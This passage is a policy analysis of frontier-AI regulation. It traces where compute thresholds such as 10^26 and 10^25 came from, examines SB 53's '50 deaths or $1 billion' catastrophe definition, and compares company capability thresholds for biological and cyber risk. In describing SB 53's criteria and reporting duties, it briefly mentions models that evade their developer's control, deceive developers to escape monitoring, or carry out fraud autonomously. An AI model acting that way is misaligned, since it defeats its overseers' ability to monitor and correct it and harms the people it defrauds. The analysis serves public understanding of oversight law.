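On 19 September, six weeks before the order, another RAND researcher proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations to the Senate (Alstott, 2023). *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* suggested that developers protect models trained with more compute than this against theft, and described such models as "several times larger than any AI system made before". That description is the closest thing to a reason for the number in any of the 2023 documents, since a threshold at that level would exclude every existing model and cover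 the next generation.

RAND also helped to draft the order. The evidence is a letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). It cites a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the compute rule. RAND did not deny contributing, and a spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter is partisan, and much of it is about alleged censorship on social media. The senator also overstated his case when he wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, because Alstott had wanted the government to be able to hold back unsafe models, while the order's compute rule only required companies to report.

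The number therefore most likely entered the order through RAND, though it may not have originated there. Alstott may have taken it from the July paper, but his testimony doesn't cite the paper. He and Matheny had both worked at the White House before joining RAND, so officials may already have had the figure in mind. The senator also pointed out that Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in overseeing the company. This connects RAND to an AI developer, but it is not evidence that Anthropic supplied the number.

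It is also possible that the US government chose 10^26 independently, because anyone who wanted a power of ten just above the largest training run in 2023 would have arrived at that figure. Company staff are on record as having helped to publish the figure before the government adopted it, but it is only a guess that the government got it from them.

### Europe's 10^25

Less is known about where the European number came from. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no category for models with systemic risk, but the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 included the compute threshold. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, observes that neither the EU nor the US explained its choice of number. It quotes the Commission's stated reason for using compute, which is that the capabilities of models above the threshold "are not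 yet well enough understood". This is a reason to monitor such models, but it would support a threshold of 10^24 or 10^26 just as well.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn do not name anyone who proposed 10^25. It is exactly a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, but that does not show where it came from. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* places 10^26 above the frontier, where models may have new abilities that are hard to predict, and 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already be dangerous. It describes 10^24 as the most cautious of the three, but one that might burden developers needlessly. On this reading, the EU threshold covered the strongest models of the day and the US threshold applied only to the next ones, though this does not show why anyone chose these thresholds.

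### A stopgap becomes state law

The order set 10^26 as a temporary threshold, to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined which models were subject to reporting. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary to write that definition and update it regularly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending both the reporting duty and the requirement to define and update the threshold. State bills kept the 10^26 figure but not the instruction to revise it.

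The wording gives some support to CSIS's finding that state legislators took the number from the order. The order refers to "integer or floating-point operations", and California's SB 1047 and SB 53 use the same phrase. Two drafters working independently could easily choose the same round number, but they are less likely to describe it with the same detailed phrase.

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024, however little compute it had used. This second test would have kept the law from falling behind as training became more efficient. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators kept the 10^26 threshold but dropped the second test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million.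 *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that this replaced a safeguard against missing powerful models that used little compute with one against covering cheap models that used a lot.

The cost floor made little difference at first, since a run of 10^26 operations cost around $100 million anyway. Clark estimated the cost at $69 million before allowing for failed runs and $104 million after, so a developer near the floor could have been covered or exempt depending on which runs it counted.

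SB 53, which became law after SB 1047 failed, has no cost floor and instead pairs the compute threshold with a revenue test. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with gross annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and meet the other stricter requirements. The revenue test spares small companies as compute gets cheaper. However, a young company with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a very dangerous model and still count as small. Anthropic's 2026 proposal would cover such a company through an alternative test based on research spending.

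New York's RAISE Act originally had the $100 million floor and covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The legislature removed both provisions in March 2026 and adopted California's language, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Illinois's SB 315 also matches California's definition.

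American officials used thresholds lower than 10^26 for some purposes. A Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 bans certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations and requires investors to notify the government of some deals above 10^23. The government apparently wanted to know more about what Chinese companies were doing than about what American companies were doing.

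### What the numbers assume

A compute threshold is useful only if more compute tends to mean more danger. Anderljung and colleagues reviewed the research on scaling and found good evidence that models reliably get better at their training task as compute grows, and usually at related tasks, although particular abilities can appear without warning. The link between capability and danger is less certain. *Legal Considerations* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that a rule built on two proxies can easily stop serving its purpose.

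The order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Its drafters evidently thought that the same amount of computation could be far more dangerous with some data than with others. Governor Newsom made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047, writing that small specialised models could be as risky as large general ones.

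Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab, was a listed author of the July 2023 paper. A year later she wrote that there was "no clear scientific support" for using compute as a proxy for risk, and that the existing thresholds were shortsighted. Her two positions are compatible, because the earlier paper gave 10^26 only as an example and listed its drawbacks. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz complained that curing cancer might require a model of that size, which is a weak objection to a duty to report, though it would be a good one to a ban.

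Neither threshold counts the compute that a model uses after training, either. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and Maldonado notes that much of their cost comes from answering each query. By the arithmetic above, a model with 405 billion parameters performs about 8 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer that takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 8 × 10^16 operations. A developer can therefore get better results on hard problems by letting a model reason for longer, without changing the model's legal status.

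The assumption that training efficiency stays constant looks the weakest in 2026. Anderljung and colleagues warned from the start that, as training methods improve, a model below the threshold becomes more likely to be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in October 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in October 2026, just above the European threshold but an eighth of the American one.

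The actual rate at which compute requirements are falling is harder to estimate. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, writing in 2026, report that leading labs have trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones needed, and expect the trend to speed up. They cite developers' claims that mixture-of-experts models cost much less to train. Another example is the hierarchical reasoning model, a 2025 design that has shown promising results on complex reasoning with fewer parameters. Griffin, a design from Google DeepMind, performed about as well as a standard model despite being trained on less than a sixth as many tokens. If a saving of that size held for the largest models, work that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25. But Griffin dates from 2024, and none of these examples shows that a leading model of 2026 fell below 10^26. They are decent evidence that compute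 requirements are falling, but poor evidence of how fast.

Distillation is a more immediate problem for the thresholds because it doesn't require a new scientific advance. Once someone has trained a large model, a developer can train a smaller one to reproduce much of its behaviour with a fraction of the compute. New York's original definition would have covered at least some of these smaller models. In March 2026, the legislature changed the definition to match California's, which made the two states consistent but removed the only part that addressed distillation.

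The largest training runs keep growing. When Biden signed the order, no model on the market had crossed 10^26 operations. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. She objects that a threshold meant for a handful of systems will soon cover a couple of hundred.

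Whether that is a failure depends on what the threshold was for. A threshold meant to identify the few most advanced models at any time will clearly stop working. But if the purpose was to identify models that could do serious harm, the number of them doesn't matter much, because a model that can help someone build a weapon does not become safer when 199 others can do the same. It might become safer if society's defences improve, a possibility that Anderljung and colleagues raise, but that would have to be shown.

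### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for compute thresholds is that other measures are worse when a regulator has to decide whether a model is covered. Developers plan large training runs carefully, for financial and technical reasons, so they know roughly how much compute a run will use before it starts, when there is no model to test. They would also find it hard to disguise the figure afterwards. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, told reporters in 2024 that compute was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have". He accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what they should, but thought this was a poor argument for doing nothing.

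Most defenders want compute to decide only which models are examined more closely. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, valued the 10^26 threshold because it clearly excluded models that tests had already shown to be incapable of critical harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* recommends compute as an initial measure before proper evaluation. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it called 10^26 "an acceptable starting point" but added that some powerful models might not be covered.

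A compute threshold can wrongly include or exclude a model, and EU law provides a way to correct both mistakes. A developer above 10^25 can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that has equivalent capabilities or impact. The US order's interim threshold allowed neither correction. Crossing 10^26 was enough to trigger the reporting duty, and developers had nothing to report for a general-purpose model below it. This was tolerable when the duty was only to report, but it matters more under a law such as SB 53, where the developer of a powerful model below the threshold has no duties for that model.

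A compute threshold can also change what people build. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold and release models with more errors than they would otherwise have had, though they offer this as a scenario, without an example. Anderljung and colleagues identified a different loophole, in which one company publishes the weights of a model just below the threshold and someone else trains it further until the combined total is well above it. SB 1047's final text partly dealt with this by covering a modified version of a covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million, but it did not address models that had started below the threshold.

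### Who can move the line

Nobody expects either threshold to stay right for long, so it matters who has the authority to change it. LawAI, a legal research institute, prefers compute thresholds to rules based on developer size, but it told California's expert group on frontier models that any threshold would inevitably become obsolete and that lawmakers should make updating central to the design.

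| Rule | Compute threshold | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | The Secretary of Commerce had to replace it and then keep the replacement current |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can amend it by delegated act |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | A state department reviews it each year; the legislature decides |
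| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | The legislature can amend it, and rewrote the rest of the definition in March 2026 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | The legislature can amend it |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Left to a presidential decree | The government can amend the decree |

Among jurisdictions that put the number in the statute itself, the EU has the most direct procedure for changing it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold, or add benchmarks to it, by delegated act in response to better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The Commission can do this without reopening the whole Act, because it adopts delegated acts on its own under powers in the original law. They take effect unless the Parliament or the member states' governments object.

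California moved in the opposite direction between its two bills. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set a new compute threshold from 2027. SB 53 instead requires the Department of Technology to assess whether the definition still reflects technical developments, scientific literature and international standards, and leaves any change to the legislature. Elected officials are therefore accountable for changes, but the 10^26 threshold stays in force until they agree on one.

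By the middle of 2026 the EU was still using a threshold of 10^25 and the three states 10^26. Proposals for change went in different directions. A bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, would write California's definition into federal law, while Anthropic's 2026 proposal would lower the threshold to 10^25. Maldonado wants Congress to move from a fixed amount of compute to a definition based on dangerous capabilities, which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would write and update. California's Department of Technology must complete its first assessment by 1 January 2027. If it finds that the threshold, which Biden's order introduced as a stopgap, no longer fits, the legislature will still have to pass an amendment to change it.

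## The "50 deaths or $1 billion" definition of catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" roughly as the risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The yearly review that the law requires covers its definitions of frontier models and frontier developers, but not this harm threshold.

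Several duties besides publishing a framework depend on the definition. Every frontier developer must tell the state if such a risk materializes and causes harm, and none may make materially false statements about these risks. The law also protects certain employees who report these risks.

### How the figures came down

In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave the same dollar figure but referred only to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". OpenAI first specified thousands of people in April 2025, in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which also replaced the term "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm".

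California legislators began with a lower sum, $500 million, and no casualty figure. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* summarizes an early version of the bill, which covered weapons that cause "mass casualties" and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. That version applied the same dollar threshold to a model that acted autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a person. Fortune (2024) reported that the bill still referred to mass casualties and $500 million when the Assembly approved it in August 2024.

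| Date | Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, first safety framework | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first safety framework | "Many individuals" dead or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| 2024 | California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million |
| February 2025 | xAI, draft framework | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
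| April 2025 | OpenAI, second version | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| July 2025 | California, SB 53 as amended | More than 100 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| August 2025 | xAI, revised framework | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| September 2025 | California, SB 53 as enacted | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |

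The legislature did not copy its figures from Anthropic or OpenAI. Even if "thousands" means only 1,000 people and "hundreds of billions" only $100 billion, the companies' thresholds are 20 times California's for people harmed and 100 times for financial damage. A disaster could be catastrophic under SB 53 and fall far short of either company's definition.

The definitions in all these texts have the same form, in which an event is catastrophic if it passes either a number of casualties or an amount of damage. Anthropic's version is the oldest in the table, but Anthropic wrote that it had designed its commitments in the spirit of work by ARC Evals (now METR) and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. Governments may therefore have influenced companies before being influenced by them. This form is also an obvious way to describe a disaster,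 so two drafters could have thought of it separately.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, is a harder case because its figures match California's. In February 2025, xAI's *Draft Risk Management Framework* (2025) gave particular attention to requests that posed a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Five months later, the July text of SB 53 had the same two figures and the phrase "foreseeable and material risk". xAI published first, on these dates, but SB 53 had been before the legislature since January and the July text was not its first. xAI's draft also singled out attacks on critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 had done the year before. The company could have taken its figures from a bill, or the company and the legislators could have taken them from the same third party.

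In August, xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) repeated the figure of 100 deaths, but within weeks California had lowered its own figure to 50.

The law's influence on the companies is easier to see after enactment. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework". On 31 December 2025, the day before the law took effect, xAI issued its policy under a new title, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025). Anthropic called its separate compliance document the Frontier Compliance Framework.

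New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share California's definition of a frontier model, so California is a likely source of their harm thresholds too, though the shared definition doesn't prove it. Anthropic's 2026 draft federal bill reuses California's thresholds of 50 deaths or $1 billion.

### What the definition requires

The shorthand "50 deaths" is misleading because SB 53 refers to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is large enough. A chemical attack in a railway station that killed 30 people and badly injured another 100 would easily pass California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's.

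The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the statute defines neither word. In ordinary legal usage, a foreseeable risk is one that a careful person in the developer's position could anticipate, and a material risk is one large enough to matter to a decision. Although the definition sets exact thresholds for deaths and damage, it gives no probability, so it is unclear how likely the disaster has to be.

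The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This is a looser causal test than Anthropic's in 2023, which covered only harm that was "directly caused" by a model and would not have occurred without it. Suppose a group would eventually have made a weapon from textbooks, but a model solved the hardest step and saved the group a year. The model arguably contributed materially to the attack, though the attack might have happened anyway. The early version of SB 1047 was somewhere between the two, since it covered harm that would have been "significantly more difficult" to cause without the model.

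All the harm must also arise from a "single incident". The July text had allowed a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered a long campaign. If an AI agent stole $5,000 from each of 300,000 people over six months, the total would be $1.5 billion, and under the July wording the thefts could count as one scheme. Under the enacted wording, the developer can argue that each theft was a separate incident, far below the $1 billion threshold.

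Finally, the model must have done at least one of three things: given "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or carried out, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

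That last condition made the law much narrower than the July version, which included any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". If a criminal gang directs a model step by step to shut down a hospital network, the attack appears to fall outside the definition because humans supervised it, however many patients die. The definition would apply if the gang used the model to make nerve gas, because assistance is enough for weapons. This difference matters because a person using a capable model is at least as plausible a threat as a model acting alone.

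SB 53 also excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, and from information that is already public in much the same form in "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not a rival's model, to show that its own model added nothing new.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both adopted a similar rule. In 2023, Anthropic measured risk against what people could do with search engines and textbooks. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline because it feared a race to the bottom in which each developer excused its own model by pointing to the danger of the others. The test in OpenAI's 2025 framework is whether someone could cause the same harm with tools available in 2021 and without frontier AI. The law resembles the companies' policies more closely here than in its numbers, but at least the general idea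 has a documented public source. The expert group that Governor Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 recommended in June 2025 that policymakers focus on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to that of older technologies such as search engines.

### The missing reasons

The casualty figure fell from 100 to 50 between the bill's 8 July and 5 September versions. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, still gave the figure as 100. It was 50 by the committee's next hearing, on 11 September.

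For that second hearing, the committee's September *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) listed thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They had dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. Halving the casualty figure made the bill cover more, so it doesn't belong on this list, but its absence leaves the change unexplained.

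The committee explained other parts of the definition. It quoted the expert group on marginal risk and argued that each of the three listed causes involves something that used to require an expert. For example, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making one. This argument is a decent reason to worry about those three causes. The committee also mentioned a model's ability to write malware, but the enacted text no longer covers a model that only writes malware for a human attacker. In its explanation of the definition, the committee gave no reason for choosing 50 people or $1 billion.

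The bill's supporters may have obtained the lower casualty figure in return for concessions, as the same round of amendments removed "scheme, or course of conduct" and most assistance with cyberattacks. The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and Anthropic supported it. Any of them might have asked for 50, but this is a guess.

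The committee also did not say why legislators chose $1 billion after using $500 million in SB 1047. It reported a late amendment that excludes a fall in share value from property damage. Without that amendment, a minor incident could have legally counted as a catastrophe if it frightened investors enough to reduce a large company's market value by $1 billion.

### Dollars per death

A definition with two alternative limits implies an exchange rate between them. If 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage are equally catastrophic, then

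$1,000,000,000 ÷ 50 = $20 million per death

The July version set the thresholds at 100 deaths or $1 billion, which implied a value of $10 million per death. Legislators then halved the number of deaths but kept the dollar figure, doubling the implied value to $20 million. This suggests that nobody was trying to keep the two thresholds in proportion.

US agencies have a standard figure for comparing deaths with financial losses, the value of a statistical life. It is the total that a large group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 was $13.7 million, which is the total if, for instance, 100,000 people would each pay $137 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000.

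At that value, 50 deaths are equivalent to $685 million and 100 deaths to $1.37 billion, and $1 billion is equivalent to about 73 deaths. The July text's threshold of 100 deaths was therefore higher than the $1 billion property threshold, while the enacted text's threshold of 50 is lower. Both texts imply a value per life within a factor of two of the federal figure, which is fairly close for numbers that came without a published calculation.

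The companies' ratio is much higher. If OpenAI's limits mean 1,000 people and $100 billion, the rate is $100 million per person, five times California's and about seven times the Department of Transportation's. The wording also allows other rates, such as about $22 million (with $200 billion and 9,000 people) or $450 million (with $900 billion and 2,000 people). On most readings, though, economic damage has to be very large before OpenAI counts it as severe. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would not qualify, even though that is 50 times California's threshold.

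These ratios are only a rough guide. SB 53 counts a serious injury the same as a death, whereas federal analysts value most injuries at a fraction of a life. OpenAI refers to "economic damage", which can include lost business, while SB 53 requires "damage to, or loss of, property". A week-long port shutdown might therefore cost well over $1 billion in trade but destroy very little that a court would recognise as property.

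SB 53 sets separate limits for deaths and property damage, and meeting either is enough, but the law has no way to add the two together. An incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would therefore meet neither limit. Using the Department of Transportation's value for a life, the combined loss would be about $1.45 billion, more than twice that of an incident that killed 50 people and damaged nothing. A single limit on the total loss would avoid this, but the legislature would have to openly set a dollar value on a life, which few legislators would want to vote on.

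The exact figure also matters more for some dangers than for others. OpenAI wrote that a new pathogen of the worst class could kill millions of people, which would be catastrophic under every text in the table. The choice between 50, 100 and 1,000 deaths determines whether events such as a chemical attack, a disabled hospital network or an AI agent sabotaging a factory count as catastrophic.

### Harms below the line

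SB 53 focuses on catastrophe "rather than more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns", according to *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. A model that screened job applicants unfairly could harm millions of people without meeting the definition of catastrophic risk, because discrimination isn't among the listed causes. Autonomous fraud can qualify as "theft by false pretense", but only if a single incident costs more than $1 billion. Two hundred separate accidents that each killed one person would not qualify, because deaths are also counted per incident.

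The Assembly committee knew it was setting aside the better-documented harms. Its September analysis lists deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and worker displacement among the risks that already have real-world effects. The law instead deals with widespread harm by malicious users and loss of human control, which the analysis describes as less established and still a matter of scientific debate.

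The defence is that a narrow law needs a high threshold. If developers had to assess every way a model might hurt someone, the few risks that could kill thousands might get lost in a very long report. OpenAI similarly says its own high bar is meant to ensure that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". Anthropic presented its 2023 policy as one part of its safety work, alongside separate efforts on misinformation, bias and privacy. The California legislature wanted to alert the public to serious risks without burdening smaller companies. SB 53 does not prevent the state from dealing with discrimination or fraud in other laws.

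This defence is convincing for risk assessments, which are expensive and should focus on the worst outcomes. It is less convincing for incident reports, because they cost developers little and small failures are often the only warning of large ones.

In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) say the bar for incident reports is significantly higher than in earlier drafts, and warn that governments may find it harder to address future harms if companies share less information. Singer was a lead writer of the expert group's report, so this criticism comes from someone broadly sympathetic to the law.

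A developer must report some incidents even if they harm fewer than 50 people. A loss of control or a theft of model weights must be reported if it kills or injures even one person. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The July version covered any unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt, and any loss of control that caused financial or property damage, however small. That wording might well have covered the break-in at Hugging Face a year later, if the company's losses counted as damage and the behaviour of OpenAI's agents counted as a loss of control. The enacted wording instead requires death or bodily injury.

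### Changing the number

The expert group had advised that policymakers should be able to update the thresholds that decide which developers and models a law covers, and even replace the metrics used. The legislature built its annual review around those thresholds. Changing the figure of 50 people would require an ordinary amendment, and nothing in the law would prompt one.

The definition does not adjust the $1 billion limit for inflation, so the limit will fall in real terms as prices rise. If they rise by 3 per cent a year, $1 billion in ten years' time will buy what about $744 million buys today, and smaller losses will count as catastrophic. The casualty limit will not change, so the implied price of a death will fall from $20 million to about $15 million in today's money.

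California should soon have some evidence of how the definition works in practice. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, must publish a yearly summary of those it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymized and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents companies reported, but not which companies were involved or how close any incident came to the threshold.

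## Capability thresholds for biological and cyber risk

SB 53 defines how much harm counts as a catastrophe, but large developers decide which model capabilities could cause one. Most describe those capabilities in a sentence or two. The table compares four companies' wording with two public texts. The entries for Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which collected the versions in force in December 2025. Anthropic's entry comes from its July 2026 policy. A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about.

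| Text | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" | Powerful attacks on a wide range of targets, through automated discovery and use of flaws |
| Meta, February 2025 | Small groups with low or moderate skill can succeed at complex biological and chemical work | Automated break-in to a well-protected company network, or automated use of critical zero-days before defenders can fix them |
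| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets novices create known threats. Critical: an expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can do all the technical work itself | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
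| SB 53, September 2025 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Google DeepMind, in force December 2025 | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lower: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Higher: can replace the scarce specialists needed for a new weapon | None |

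Anthropic's 2025 policy listed cyber operations as an ability that needed investigation. The company had not settled on a threshold, partly because defenders might use the same ability. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's July 2026 policy has no entry for cyberattacks.

### Which similarities have a source

In the best-documented case of borrowing, a company took wording from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice. Its description of chemical and biological risk repeats a passage of about 30 words from the Code almost exactly. It also uses SB 53's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but leaves out serious injuries.

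OpenAI took the categories of risk in the compliance document from public texts, but decided for itself how capable a model must be to reach each risk tier. The second and third tiers are, nearly word for word, the High and Critical levels from its 2025 Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also names two general influences, METR's original proposal for safety frameworks and the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, but it does not trace the wording of any threshold to either. According to *Common Elements*, a national security memorandum directed the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, to test models for dangerous abilities, but an instruction to test for an ability doesn't establish what level of it is unacceptable.

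Other similarities have no documented source. The 2023 order refers to "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", and OpenAI's High threshold, published 18 months later, refers to "automating the discovery and exploitation" of vulnerabilities. SB 53's "expert-level assistance" resembles phrases in the frameworks of Amazon and Magic, a developer of coding models. These may be borrowings or the field's usual vocabulary.

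The order's capability wording had little practical effect. *Legal Considerations* calls that part of the definition subjective and contrasts it with the compute rule, which determined who had to report. Officials could therefore apply the reporting duty without judging whether a model had "substantially" lowered a barrier.

### Who receives the help

The order, OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's lower threshold all focus on the risk from novices. Anthropic explained its focus in May 2025, saying it was concerned about large numbers of people using models without safeguards. Far more people have a science degree than have experience with dangerous pathogens, so a small rise in each person's chance of success could add up.

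An expert may get more out of a model than a novice, because an expert can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. OpenAI's compliance document assigns its lowest tier to a model that lowers barriers only for experts. Microsoft rates a model Medium if it gives a PhD-level expert some help with a known weapon, and High if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general science education. Both rankings make sense if there are enough novices to outweigh the experts' better odds of success, but the definitions contain no estimate of the number of novices or the difference in odds.

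Google DeepMind defines the user by resources rather than skill, so its wording covers an expert with few resources but not a well-resourced amateur. SB 53 describes the quality of the help but not who receives it. A model could therefore give "expert-level assistance" even if most novices could not use it.

### The baseline

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have, so its size depends on which tools one takes as the baseline. OpenAI's baseline for its High biological threshold is the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its higher weapons threshold, Anthropic now gives the example of a baseline with only the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models could already provide would not count as uplift.

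A fixed baseline date prevents a series of small increases from going unnoticed. Suppose each new model makes an attacker 20 per cent more likely to succeed than the last. After five models, the attacker is about two and a half times as likely to succeed (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5), but a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never measure an increase of more than 20 per cent. The drawback is that researchers can't give volunteers the internet as it was in 2021. They can block chatbots, but they can't easily remove everything published since.

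Meta's baseline is harder to identify because its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) objects that this leaves it unclear whether a model meets the test when a rival model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same. If the baseline includes rival models, the test encourages the race to the bottom that Anthropic feared in 2023. The Center also criticised Meta for requiring a model to have all the abilities that a threat depends on, since a model that solved only one important step would fall below the threshold.

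### Adjectives and numbers

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria, including that it be measurable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. But the company's biological threshold depends on "meaningful" assistance, which is hard to measure because "meaningful" doesn't specify an amount.

A few companies have set numerical thresholds. Magic's cyber threshold includes a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new zero-days, or of breaking critical infrastructure, by at least 90 per cent. This measures something close to the harm people fear, but someone would have to estimate the cost with and without the model. xAI's 2025 framework instead required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. An outsider with the questions could check that quickly, but it measures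 how often a model refuses, so a very dangerous model that reliably refused would pass.

Google DeepMind's "expected harm" shows what a full calculation would need. In its simplest form:

added harm = attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 1,000 people attempt something and a model makes each of them 1.4 times as likely to succeed. On average, the model adds 20 successes if the original chance was 5 per cent, but 0.4 if it was 0.1 per cent. The uplift ratio is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether the help is significant.

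Thresholds also treat danger as arriving suddenly, although abilities usually grow gradually. Anthropic conceded in March 2025 that its thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyber "pretty vague" and its Critical threshold "extremely high". It also warns that AI could massively boost human hackers before it automates their work. OpenAI's wording may cover some of that boost, because it refers to removing bottlenecks "including by" automation, which implies that other ways of removing them count too. A somewhat arbitrary threshold is still better than none, because a company needs some point at which it must act.

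### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on biological uplift comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which filter dangerous requests, were off.

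The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five laboratory tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus. Almost none of the staff, and none of those who assessed the results, knew which group a participant belonged to. The researchers' main measure, which they registered in advance, was how many people in each group completed a core sequence of three tasks.

Four of the people who had AI models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of those who had only the internet (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of one person.

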